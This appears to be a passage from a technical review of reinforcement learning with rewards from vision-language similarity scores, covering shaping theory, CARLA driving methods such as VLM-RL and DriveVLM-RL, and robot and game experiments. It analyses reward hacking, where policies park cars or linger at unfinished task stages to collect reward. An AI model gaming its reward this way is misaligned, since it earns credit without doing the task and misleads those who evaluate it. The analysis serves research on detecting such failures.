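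Suppose the similarity score is used as the potential, and the parked car starts at $\Phi = 0.6$. If the car stays parked, it receives $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.006$ at every step, for a discounted total of −0.6. If it pulls away, it receives $0.99 \times 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.093$ once and −0.007 at every later step, which also totals −0.6. If it then crashes, the last step gives −0.7, and the total is still −0.6. The task reward of 10 is still worth only 0.49 at the start, but because the potential adds the same total in all three cases, any chance of arriving makes driving better than parking.

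The final potential must be zero. A constant reward of 0.6 per step can be written as shaping with a potential of −60 in every state, since $0.99 \times (-60) + 60 = 0.6$. But the formula would then add a reward of 60 at the moment of the crash, to bring the potential back to zero. Ordinary training leaves that reward out, which is why a constant could change the best policy in the table above. Robot episodes that stop at a time limit raise a similar problem. After 50 steps $\gamma^T$ is still about 0.61, so a program that omits the final term rewards the arm for ending on a high-scoring frame.

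The guarantee also fails if the car gains reward when its score rises but loses none when the score falls. If it gained 0.1 for each rise of 0.1, for example, it could keep collecting reward by repeatedly approaching a clear stretch of road and turning back. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that lack the potential-based form. Huang and colleagues call the main reward in DriveVLM-RL a shaping reward, but the theorem does not cover it because the car receives it for the state it is in at each step.

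The learned score must also remain a function of the state. A similarity score computed from one frame meets this condition, but a score computed from the last eight frames meets it only if the state includes those frames. If engineers retrain the reward model during the run, the value added on entering a state may differ from the value subtracted on leaving it, in which case the terms no longer cancel.

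Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the task reward but starts with Q-values set from the potential. A learned score used as the potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are promising. A bad guess can waste a lot of training time, but experience can correct it. For the simulated arm that Fu and colleagues found stuck beside a door handle, shaping would remove the steady reward for staying there but would not guarantee that the arm ever finds the handle.

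The same property severely limits the method when the learned score is the only source of the goal. Without a task reward, every policy in the example has a return of −0.6, so the parked car does as well as any other and there is nothing to learn. Adding a task reward for arrival makes arrival the only goal. Because the score's contribution cancels, a policy that mounts the pavement to arrive sooner would beat one that waits behind a bus, no matter how much higher the second policy's similarity score was. In a manipulation task with a clear success signal, the score can serve just as a hint. In driving, designers need the score to affect which policy is best, but then its errors also affect which policy is best.

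### VLM-RL's combined reward

VLM-RL takes a different route, in which the score sets a target speed. Huang and colleagues multiply the rescaled contrasting score $r'_t$, which is 0 at a raw score of −0.03 and 1 at a raw score of 0, by the maximum speed $v_{\max}$. The speed term measures how close the car's actual speed $v_t$ is to that target:

$$v_t^{\text{target}} = r'_t\, v_{\max}, \qquad f_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v_t - v_t^{\text{target}}|}{v_{\max}}$$

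A score of −0.006, for example, becomes 0.8 after rescaling and gives a target of 80% of maximum speed. The program then multiplies the speed term by three others, each between 0 and 1:

$$r_t^{\text{comb}} = f_{\text{speed}} \cdot f_{\text{centre}} \cdot f_{\text{angle}} \cdot f_{\text{stability}}$$

These measure how close the car is to the centre of its lane, how closely its heading follows the road, and how steady its lateral position is. In the main text, Huang and colleagues weight this product by $\rho$ and add it to a sparse task reward.

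On a clear road the design goes a long way towards solving the parked-car problem. Suppose the other three terms equal 1, the score is the same whether the car moves or not, and a moving car holds the target speed exactly. The moving car then earns 1 per step and the parked car earns $1 - r'_t$. Setting their returns equal gives a break-even crash rate of

$$h^* = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{r'_t}{1 - r'_t}$$

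With a discount factor of 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Contrasting score | Target speed, share of maximum | Reward per step when parked | Crash rate above which parking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.006 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| −0.015 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| −0.024 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.0025 |
| −0.03 or lower | 0% | 1 | Parking is always at least as good |

In the top row, driving remains worthwhile at a crash rate more than twenty times the 0.0017 figure for the plain similarity reward. This advantage shrinks as the score falls and disappears at −0.03.

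Under these formulas, the combined reward can fall when the similarity score rises. For a car travelling at half the maximum speed, the speed term is 1 when the score is −0.015. If the scene improves and the score rises to 0, the target speed doubles and the speed term falls to 0.5. For a parked car, every improvement in the scene lowers the reward. Theorem 1 in the same paper is about a policy that maximises the contrasting score, so it would not describe a policy trained on the combined reward even if its assumptions held.

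As a second consequence, a parked car earns the full speed term wherever the score indicates an accident. If it is also straight and centered in its lane, the other terms can all equal 1, because a stationary car does not drift. Its return is then 100, the maximum for the combined reward at this discount factor. Huang and colleagues prove that training on this reward converges to a local optimum, but that optimum could be a parked car.

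Stopping is right when something blocks the road. In another of the paper's plotted episodes, the car's reward was highest while it stood still behind a stationary vehicle, then fell sharply when it started moving again too soon. But the formula gives the same reward for stopping when the other vehicle has left plenty of room to pass, or when nothing is there and CLIP has misjudged the image. A policy could exploit this by stopping wherever the score is low and staying there.

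The pseudocode for the full training procedure supports both consequences. It uses the same rescaling, the same kind of speed target and the same product, then overwrites the stored reward with the result. It omits the task reward that the main text adds, but including it would make little difference. With $\rho = 1$, a reward of 1 for arriving after 300 steps is worth about 0.05, against 100 for the ideally parked car. Neither consequence would hold under the shorter listing, whose different rescaling would set the target at or slightly above maximum speed in every scene, so that a parked car would earn nothing. But then the car behind the stationary vehicle could not have earned its highest reward at a standstill, as it does in the plotted episode. This is further evidence that the shorter listing contains an error.

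This weakness is derived from the formulas, not observed in a trained policy. Huang and colleagues report no policy that sought out accident-like scenes, and their main policy kept moving, at an average of 17.4 km/h in training. Their run with the CLIP model ViT-H-14 may be related. The car averaged only about 2 km/h and had the lowest collision rate of the four models tested, which they interpret as a failure to learn basic navigation. But if that model's scores lay mostly below −0.03, the reward would have favoured near-standstill, and the policy would have learned what it was trained to do. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a log of the raw scores during ordinary driving would help considerably.

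DriveVLM-RL keeps the target speed but widens the window. Huang and colleagues give −0.1 and 0.2 as example limits for the sum of the fixed-sentence and risk-sentence scores. Small errors then affect the target less, since a shift of 0.003 in the raw score moves it by 1% of maximum speed instead of 10%. But the wider window may also set the target too low. If the fixed-sentence scores stay within VLM-RL's window of −0.03 to 0, and the detector finds nothing that triggers the risk sentence, the target lies between 23% and 33% of maximum speed. A car parked on a clear road would then earn at least two thirds of the full reward.

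DriveVLM-RL multiplies its reward terms, which Huang and colleagues defend as a guard against reward hacking. They rightly argue that with a weighted sum, a policy can make up for unsafe behaviour in one respect with high rewards in others. A car at the right speed and angle but far out of its lane might get 0.75 if the four terms are averaged, but almost nothing if they are multiplied. However, multiplication also weakens the signal when one term is low. If the lane term is 0.05, fully correcting the speed can add at most 0.05 to the reward. Multiplication also doesn't help when every term is high for the wrong reason, as with the car parked in front of a scene that CLIP misclassifies as an accident.

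## What driving policies trained on similarity scores did

If a parked car can collect more similarity reward than a moving one, policies trained on similarity alone should tend to park. In Huang and colleagues' VLM-RL experiments, they did. Cars trained with the four methods that relied on CLIP similarity alone averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 km/h at the end of training, and none completed a test route. The cause is much harder to establish, because the reward may have favoured standing still or the cars may have learned nothing from it.

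### The first comparison in CARLA

Huang and colleagues trained every policy in Town 2, a compact CARLA map with single-lane roads and T-junctions, among 20 simulator-controlled vehicles. They left out pedestrians and cyclists and did not consider traffic lights. They ran each method three times with different random seeds, for one million steps per run. An episode ended after 3,000 metres, or earlier if the car collided, left its lane or stood still for 90 seconds.

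The table shows averages over the three runs at the end of training. TIRL is the baseline that penalises collisions and uses no learned score. LORD-Speed adds a speed bonus to LORD's similarity reward.

| Method | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km, published | Collisions per km, collision rate ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.3% | 14,009 | 62 |
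| LORD | 0.08 | 4.9 | 9.5% | 2,904 | 19 |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 | 7.5 | 16% | 918 | 21 |
| VLM-SR | 0.31 | 5.6 | 19% | 420 | 34 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.47 | 34 | 29% | 85 | 8.5 |
| LORD-Speed | 18.1 | 817 | 92% | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 1,780 | 68% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

TIRL had the lowest collision rate of any method, about a fiftieth of VLM-RL's, but its car covered only 21 centimetres per episode. Per kilometre, it collided more often than VLM-RL's car. Huang and colleagues attribute TIRL's low collision rate to a failure to learn basic driving.

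Their published figures for collisions per kilometre also need care, since TIRL's 14,009 would mean a collision every 7 centimetres. Each episode has at most one collision, because a collision ends it, so dividing the collision rate by the average distance gives a rough check. For TIRL, this gives 62 collisions per kilometre. The published figure may be an average of ratios computed separately for each episode, which would give enormous weight to episodes in which the car hardly moved. The time-based figures are similarly inconsistent, with 14 collisions per 1,000 steps but nearly 55,000 steps between collisions. The published and recalculated columns both rank VLM-RL best and TIRL worst in this table, but the published one greatly exaggerates the gap.

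A car that keeps moving can also drive badly despite a low collision rate. Chen-SAC, a baseline with a hand-written reward for speed, lane keeping and smooth steering, averaged 19.9 km/h and had a collision rate of 12%, but its episodes averaged 148 metres, far short of 3,000. At that speed the car was rarely stuck, so most episodes must have ended because it left its lane.

LORD-Speed, which adds a bonus for speed, raised the car's average speed from 0.08 to 18.1 km/h and completed about two routes per episode. It also crashed in 92% of episodes. The policy could evidently learn to move in this setting once part of the reward favoured motion, but LORD's similarity term did little to make the movement safe.

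### How much of VLM-RL's success came from CLIP

VLM-RL, which uses the CLIP score to set a target speed, completed 4.4 routes per training episode, more than any other method. Huang and colleagues report a 10.5% lower collision rate and 104.6% higher route completion than the best earlier methods. The collision figure matches a comparison with Revolve, whose reward is program code that a language model wrote with human feedback, while the route completion figure matches a comparison with LORD-Speed.

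The tests used the best checkpoint of each run, driven over ten fixed routes. This could hide reward hacking, in which a policy typically improves and later collapses, so the figures from the end of training are a better place to look for it. VLM-RL reached the destination on 93% of routes, Revolve on 83% and LORD-Speed on 67%. VLM-RL's lead over Revolve is less secure than it looks, because it may come entirely from one bad Revolve run. If each of Revolve's three runs covered the ten routes once, only success rates of 50%, 100% and 100% fit the published mean and spread.

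VLM-RL also did well in four towns where it had not trained. Its success rate was 100% in Town 1 and 87% in Towns 3 and 5. In Town 4, where the routes were much longer, its success rate was 70%. ChatScene, a baseline with a hand-weighted reward for smooth driving, had the same rate there.

Huang and colleagues trained versions with only the positive or only the negative goal to test what the pair of sentences contributes. Both drove about as fast as the full method, but they completed about three routes per training episode instead of 4.4 and succeeded on 75% and 77% of test routes. Part of this drop may come from the rescaling, because the similarity to one sentence normally lies well above 0 and the full method's rescaling window would turn it into a constant. Huang and colleagues do not give the limits they used for the single-goal versions.

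LORD and the negative-only version both score the image against an undesired scene, but in the tests LORD's car stood still while the other averaged 19.2 km/h. Whether a car trained with a negative sentence stands still therefore depends on how the designer uses the score and on the other terms in the reward.

The ablations always keep some CLIP score in the reward, so they don't show how well a car would drive with a fixed target speed and the same terms for lane position and heading. The closest run to that experiment used the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B-32. It completed about as many routes and covered about as much distance as the run with the largest model, at a considerably lower speed. In the crash that Huang and colleagues plotted, the score from ViT-B-32 stayed around −0.02, which VLM-RL's formula converts to a target of one third of maximum speed. If the score was equally flat elsewhere,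 the car completed its routes by following a low and nearly constant target speed. The larger model may improve safety, but these results don't establish that CLIP helps the car navigate.

Another CLIP model, ViT-L-14, produced the fastest driving and the highest collision rate of the four sizes tested. With ViT-H-14, the car averaged about 2 km/h, so changing the image model can move the policy from near-standstill to reckless driving. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since these are the two middle models. A mismatch between the scores and the fixed window could explain both results.

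### The rerun with pedestrians and cyclists

For DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison in Town 2 and added 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars. They retrained all the baselines from scratch, again with three runs each. In the tests, the cars trained on similarity alone again stood still and completed no route, but the training figures are harder to reconcile with that result.

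| Method | Average speed in training (km/h) | Distance per training episode (m) | Average speed in tests (km/h) | Distance per test route (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL | 15.2 | 14 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| LORD | 15.8 | 111 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| VLM-RM | 10.9 | 62 | 0.08 | 3.6 |
| VLM-SR | 1.5 | 53 | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| RoboCLIP | 11.1 | 130 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| VLM-RL | 22.5 | 807 | 14.4 | 138 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23.1 | 1,347 | 14.5 | 187 |

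LORD averaged 0.08 km/h in training in the first paper and 15.8 km/h in the second. At 15.8 km/h, a car covers 111 metres in about 25 seconds, so the 90-second limit cannot have ended a typical episode. Only 6% of episodes contained a collision, so if the speed is right, most of the others ended with the car leaving its lane. Huang and colleagues write that LORD avoided collisions by suppressing movement, which fits the tests but not the training speed. The runs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 8.1 km/h in speed and 130 metres in distance. Perhaps the car drove in one run and not in the others, or perhaps the program calculated speed and distance from different steps.

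After VLM-RL was retrained, its test success rate fell from 93% to 40%, and its rate in Town 1 fell from 100% to 3%. Harder traffic can't fully explain the drop, because the rate also fell from 100% to 77% on roads without other vehicles. Over the four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL averaged a success rate of 5.8%, VLM-RL 6.8% and ChatScene 14.3%, although DriveVLM-RL had the lowest collision speed in each town.

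In Town 2, DriveVLM-RL reached the destination on 17 of 30 test routes (57%) over three runs of ten, the highest rate in the comparison. VLM-RL reached it on 12. DriveVLM-RL collided on 20% of routes and VLM-RL on 10%, but DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL. The standard deviation of DriveVLM-RL's collision speed was 3.02 km/h, close to the largest possible for three non-negative numbers with that average. Almost the entire average must therefore come from a single run, and three runs are too few to tell how often such a run would occur.

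For ChatScene, Chen-SAC and both versions of Revolve, the success and collision rates add up to 100%, so every test drive ended either at the destination or in a crash. The rates add up to 50% for VLM-RL and 77% for DriveVLM-RL, so the rest of their drives ended in neither. On empty roads, where neither method had any collisions, 23% of VLM-RL's drives and 30% of DriveVLM-RL's did not reach the destination. Under the published rules, such a drive can end only when the car gets stuck or leaves its lane.

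If the policy had learned to stop wherever the score is low, one would expect the car to get stuck, because a parked car receives the full combined reward when the target speed is zero. Leaving the lane would suggest ordinary steering errors. Huang and colleagues do not separate these two failures, and counting each would be the easiest available check for hacking of the combined reward.

### Collisions without a penalty

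In Huang and colleagues' test without a collision penalty, hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the car lost its later rewards. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist brought no penalty and did not end the episode. Only the learned score could discourage those collisions, so the test is more informative about the score for these road users than for vehicles.

| Method | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Such hits over the whole of training |
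|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 1,390 | 81% | 33% | 556 |
| VLM-RL | 1,024 | 17% | 34% | 608 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 865 | 23% | 27% | 476 |

DriveVLM-RL had the lowest rate of hits on vulnerable road users, as one would expect from Huang and colleagues' claim about semantic risk reasoning. The comparison with VLM-RL is a reasonable test of the added risk sentence. But the car still hit someone in more than a quarter of episodes late in training. The total of 476 has a standard deviation of 176 across runs, which is larger than the difference between that total and either of the other methods' totals.

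The difference also depends on how far the cars drove. Dividing the share of episodes with a hit by the distance gives 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL, 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene. These are minimum rates, because an episode could now contain several hits. On this measure, the risk sentence made almost no difference, and ChatScene's hand-written reward, which contains no image score, had the lowest rate. However, ChatScene's car was still by far the most likely to hit other vehicles.

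In the tests that followed, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 15 of 30 drives (50%), ChatScene on 14 (47%) and VLM-RL on 12 (40%). DriveVLM-RL again collided at much lower speeds, averaging 0.69 km/h. Its advantage in impact speed is more consistent across the experiments than its advantage in avoiding collisions.

### Whether the stationary cars hacked the reward

The case for calling this reward hacking is that standing still can satisfy the sentence, and published crash rates give a rough idea of how strong the incentive to park was. In the first comparison by Huang and colleagues, VLM-RL's policy had between 0.17 and 0.76 collisions per 1,000 steps, depending on which of their figures is used. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that drives this well earns more reward than a parked one only if its frames score about 2% to 8% higher. For a LORD reward of around 0.8, motion alone would have to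 lower the similarity to a crash by 0.013 to 0.06. There is no obvious reason why driving down an empty street would lower it that much, so parking may well have been the best policy under the reward.

The car in TIRL also stood still, although its reward included no learned score, so a stationary car does not prove that a policy exploited CLIP. But TIRL does not show that a car can end up stationary without exploiting its reward, because standing still is optimal under TIRL's reward. A control run that replaces the learned score with a constant would help here, as it would for DriveVLM-RL. If the car still stood still, its behavior would not depend on the content of the images.

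Huang and colleagues blame weak guidance. They argue that a similarity score cannot represent the changing combination of objectives that driving involves, and that a negative goal gives the policy nothing positive to aim for. If they are right, the cars' failure was signal-limited. The controls make that plausible. A single number sets both throttle (positive values) and brake (negative values), so an untrained policy that picks values at random brakes about as often as it accelerates, and its car would barely move. If training then taught the policy nothing, the car would still be parked at the end, and the score would not have risen.

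The 90-second limit gives a little more evidence on whether the policy was exploiting the reward, since such a policy might creep forward just often enough to keep the episode going. In the first comparison, LORD's average distance divided by its average speed is about 220 seconds, which suggests that the car occasionally exceeded 1 km/h. However, the algorithm keeps actions partly random during training, and that alone could have moved the car forward. In the tests, where programs usually switch this randomness off, the same calculation gives about 96 seconds per route, assuming that the published distances are totals over the ten routes. A car that stood still until the limit expired would produce about the same figure.

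A curve of the similarity score over training would help to decide between the explanations. If the return from the score rose while the car stayed parked, the policy had learned to collect it without driving, whereas a flat curve would mean the policy had not exploited the score. In both papers, Huang and colleagues plot driving outcomes such as speed, collisions and distance over training, but they plot the learned scores only within single episodes, and the appendices to VLM-RL contain only proofs and pseudocode. Qu and colleagues did plot their learned margin for Found-RL, so such a curve is not hard to produce.

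Even a rising curve would not show whether parking was the best available policy or only a local optimum. Huang and colleagues could test this without further training by applying LORD's formula to recorded drives of the VLM-RL policy and comparing the returns with those of LORD's policy.

The four methods may have failed for different reasons. With an unsuitable threshold, VLM-SR would have given its policy the same reward in every scene. LORD's score varies continuously and is high in any scene without a crash, so it is more likely to have been hacked. But LORD's reward grows with every step the car survives, so if its cars left their lanes after 25 seconds in the rerun, they also earned little reward, and those runs would be failures to optimise the score rather than cases of hacking.

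### An ablation and a claim about earlier methods

Huang and colleagues come closest to reporting reward hacking in an ablation of DriveVLM-RL. They removed the reward terms for speed, lane position and heading, and trained only on the fixed-sentence and risk-sentence scores. They call the result "defensive stagnation" and explain that a policy can maximise the learned score by staying nearly still while the road is clear.

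In the tests, the car averaged 14.02 km/h, against 14.54 km/h for the full method. It covered 132 metres per route and reached the destination on 40% of routes, as often as VLM-RL. Collisions were rare (10% of drives) but fast (9.46 km/h). Half of the drives ended in neither a success nor a collision, so some of the cars may have got stuck. Others probably drifted out of their lanes, because the reward had no terms for lane position and heading.

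The ablation had only one run, so it can't show what such a reward usually produces. But it does show that a car can learn to drive on similarity scores without a speed term, which none of the four similarity-only methods managed in either set of tests. The reward included the same exploitable sentence about a clear road, so the incentive to park did not determine the outcome here. Huang and colleagues may be right about what a policy could do under this reward, but their own run doesn't illustrate it well.

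In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that their method eliminates the reward hacking seen in earlier methods with fixed prompts. They offer no measurement to support this. Their five CARLA metrics (speed, route completion, distance, collision speed and success rate) describe only the driving. To show that an earlier policy had hacked its reward, they would also need the reward it earned.

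Their own method starts with a fixed pair of sentences, such as "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur". When the image vector differs enough from recent ones, a small VLM writes a new pair suited to the scene. A further model predicts the next image vector from the current one and the action. The reward is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho_1\, f_{\text{speed}}\, f_{\text{centre}}\, f_{\text{angle}}\, f_{\text{stability}} + \rho_2\Big[\tfrac{1}{2} s_t(l_{\text{ideal}}) - \tfrac{1}{2} s_t(l_{\text{present}})\Big] + \lambda\, \hat{s}_{t+1}(l_{\text{ideal}})$$

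where $l_{\text{present}}$ describes the current hazard, $l_{\text{ideal}}$ describes the desired scene, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the similarity computed from the predicted vector. The weights $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

Wasif and colleagues describe the product of the four vehicle terms as a veto, because it falls to zero when any of them does, and they write that the policy gets no positive reward unless it satisfies all the safety-critical conditions. In the formula, however, the veto doesn't cover the similarity terms, so a car parked on a clear road can earn reward from them even if the speed term is zero. New sentences may not change this, because little on a quiet street would trigger them. How much this matters depends on the weights.

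In Town 2, the trained policy kept moving, averaging 19.4 km/h with 98% route completion and collision speeds near zero. Adding a similarity score to a driving reward therefore does not always produce a stationary car. We cannot infer from this whether the earlier cars stood still because of hacking, since this method differs from the similarity-only methods in several ways, including an explicit term for speed.

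### Footage from real roads

Both Huang and colleagues and Wasif and colleagues also applied their rewards to real images, but neither group used the images to test whether a policy drives well on a road. For DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues scored a recording of a full-size vehicle passing a stationary obstacle. They computed the scores offline, so the scores did not affect how the vehicle drove. The combined score was positive while the road ahead was clear, turned negative when the vehicle came close to the obstacle and recovered afterwards. They present the recording as evidence that the reward generalises beyond CARLA, but a single manoeuvre shows only that the score can respond sensibly to a real obstacle. The recording also illustrates why such a score is risky to optimise. Passing the obstacle correctly brought a stretch of negative reward, which a car could have avoided by stopping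 further back.

Wasif and colleagues used 10,000 images from BDD100K, a dash-cam dataset. They converted each image into a bird's-eye map, let the policy choose one action and recorded the learned score. No car carried out the action, so errors could not accumulate as they would on a drive. They then compared the distribution of the scores with that from CARLA and found only small differences, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.028 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.105. The first measures how far the scores would have to shift on average to turn one distribution into the other, and the second is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Neither depends on which image received which score, so shuffling the scores at random among the images would leave both figures the same, even if dangerous scenes then scored as well as safe ones.

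## What robots trained on learned visual rewards did

The driving experiments did not show whether the parked cars had hacked their reward. Researchers can tell more often in robot experiments, because a simulator or an onlooker can check whether a drawer is open. Some of these experiments produced clear cases of hacking, but in many other failures the policy had nothing to exploit.

The problem predates vision-language models. In 2019, Singh and colleagues trained real robot arms with rewards from a classifier that had learned from pictures of finished tasks. A policy can fool such a classifier by reaching states unlike any in the pictures, so they had a person check some of the states that the classifier rated most successful and label each one a success or failure. In the same year, Cabi and colleagues trained a reward model on curves that people drew to mark a robot's progress through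 a video. They sent episodes from newly trained policies back for annotation, which let them correct rewards that a policy had learned to exploit. Both groups were developing methods and did not study how often policies fooled the reward.

### The hope that larger models would be harder to fool

Humanoid experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues suggested that using a larger model could prevent reward hacking. They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, with CLIP similarity as the only reward. By their own labels, it succeeded every time at five of them: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and it never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. For kneeling, they compared four CLIP models of different sizes. The policy trained with the largest always succeeded, and the policies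 trained with the other three never did. In their post about the method, they wrote that what had looked like reward hacking with small models disappeared with larger ones.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The smaller models may have failed because their rewards gave too little signal to learn from, rather than because the policies hacked them, so the larger model may not have fixed any hacking. Kneeling is also unusually easy to judge, because a single image shows whether the humanoid is doing it. It is harder to judge whether a gripper is holding a can, because the gripper itself may hide the contact.

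### Learned rewards in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested learned rewards on longer tasks in three computer games, without robots, and found that the rewards often made learning worse. (Sukai Huang, the lead author, is not the Huang who led VLM-RL.) In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player collects keys and crosses rooms full of traps. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, and the Minigrid task is a maze in which the player must touch several objects in the right order.

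Each game came with a written walkthrough, which for Montezuma's Revenge had 97 instructions. The reward model scored how similar recent play was to the current instruction, and the agent received that score as reward. Once the total reward for an instruction reached a cap, the program moved on to the next. An agent can exploit this rule even if the model makes no serious error. If the cap is 2 and a vaguely relevant frame scores 0.25, the program moves on after eight such frames, whether or not the agent has followed the instruction.

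Huang and colleagues tested two reward models adapted from other researchers' work. Pixl2R bases its reward on the current frame, while ELLM- uses the changes over recent play. The team compared both with the plain learning algorithm, which received only the game's own rare reward, and with DEIR, which adds a reward for new observations and does not use the walkthrough. The scores below combine the success rates on the separate instructions.

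| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

On their own, both learned rewards did worse than no added reward in every game, though ELLM- did only slightly worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding them to DEIR made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge but cut DEIR's score by 40% to 69% in the other two games.

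Huang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to false positives, meaning high rewards for behaviour that failed the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could earn rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off a cliff. The policies tended to collect reward from the easiest actions, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected those that needed good timing. The reward models also gave high scores when Huang and colleagues deliberately mismatched videos and instructions by playing videos backwards, changing "do" to "do not do", swapping the order of two steps or cutting one of them out.

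False positives can't explain the whole loss, because most of it occurred in Minigrid and Crafter, which both had other problems. In Minigrid, the reward models also missed many real successes, probably because its abstract shapes look nothing like the images CLIP learned from. In Crafter, the fixed walkthrough held the player back because it had no instruction for zombie attacks, and even a perfect reward model would have rewarded the player for following it.

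In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues built an artificial reward model that read the game's internal state, so it made no visual mistakes, and then damaged it in two ways. One version left out the reward for a random share of the real subgoals. The other gave a single reward of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a real subgoal, in the same share of irrelevant states. The second version reduced the final score more.

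The two versions did not contain equal amounts of reward error, though. In a game with 97 subgoals worth 1 point each and 10,000 irrelevant states, corrupting the reward for 10% of each would remove about 10 points of real reward in one version and add 100 points of false reward in the other. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, but not that one false positive is worse than one missed success.

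### Why false positives do more harm

Whether the two errors do equal harm depends on whether they strike at random. Suppose a reward model looks at the end of each episode. It pays 1 for a success with probability $a$ and 1 for a failure with probability $b$. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

$$R = a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

If the model rewards every kind of failure at the same rate $b$, and rewards successes at a higher rate $a$, the expected reward rises with the success rate $p$. The best policy is still the one that succeeds most often, and the model's errors only weaken the signal. A model that fails to reward a quarter of successes and a model that rewards a quarter of failures both have $a - b = 0.75$, so they slow learning by about the same amount.

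Real reward models make systematic errors. Suppose the task is to put a can in a bin, and the model always gives a reward when the gripper holds the can in the air. Its overall false positive rate may be low because early policies seldom lift the can. But a policy that lifts the can every time and stops there gets 1 per episode, the same as a policy that always completes the task. A policy that completes the task in 60% of attempts and gets no reward in the rest averages 0.6 per episode.

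Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a false positive that appears in 1% of early episodes may appear in nearly all later ones. Missed successes do not spread this way because they earn no reward. If the reward model overlooks every can that lands on its side, the policy can still earn reward by setting cans down upright.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a more formal route. They treat the learned reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of the return that the best policy would get from state $s$. They call the estimate pessimistic if, in every state,

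$$h(s) \le \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, h(s') \,\big]$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward and $s'$ is the next state. No state may then have a higher estimate than its best action can justify. Their theorem builds on a result by Cheng and colleagues, which limits how much return a policy can lose by relying on such estimates. One part of the limit adds up the underestimates along the best policy's path. The other adds up the overestimates along the path of the trained policy itself, and a pessimistic estimate keeps that part from growing. A single false positive can break the condition, and training may then lead the policy to exactly the states where the overestimates are largest.

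The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a policy may lose far less. Missed successes can also do harm. For example, an estimate of zero in every state is perfectly pessimistic, but a policy can learn nothing from it.

### Rising reward and no assembled nut

Huang and colleagues left Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks, out of their experiments because they considered its tasks too short for reward errors to build up. Two years later, one of the clearest cases of hacking occurred on that benchmark. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Their reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that can answer questions about video. At every time step, the program gave the model the instruction and a few frames from the episode so far, and prompted it to output 1 if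 the task was complete and 0 otherwise.

Demonstrations gave the policy a good start. The learning algorithm combines a policy that imitates them with one that learns from reward, and at each step it takes whichever action has the higher estimated return. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never assembled the nut. The same algorithm could learn the task with the true reward. It reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80% on the four Meta-World tasks that Gumbsch and colleagues used, even though it received that reward only at the end of each episode.

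They also measured how the model scored successful demonstrations. They cut off three demonstrations per task at every possible point, which produced clips of unfinished and completed work. The last two tasks in the table come from RoboMimic, another simulated benchmark.

| Task | Completed clips that the model scored 1 | Unfinished clips that the model scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg (Meta-World) | 0.6% | 5.3% |
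| Pull a box with a stick (Meta-World) | 0% | 0% |
| Pick and place a can (RoboMimic) | 100% | 26.1% |
| Square nut onto peg (RoboMimic) | 33.3% | 1.4% |

In the first row, the model rewarded unfinished work about nine times as often as finished work. An arm could therefore have collected reward repeatedly by lingering at an earlier stage, but would have received almost none for setting the nut on the peg and leaving it there. In one example, the model classified the task as successful while the arm was still picking up the nut. Because finished work scored lower than unfinished work, the problem was more than a local optimum, and better exploration would not have fixed it.

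In the stick row, by contrast, the model returned 0 for every clip, so a policy trained on similar scores would have had nothing to learn from or exploit. The same model can therefore produce a hackable reward for one task and a reward with too little signal to learn from for another, even on the same benchmark and with the same form of instruction.

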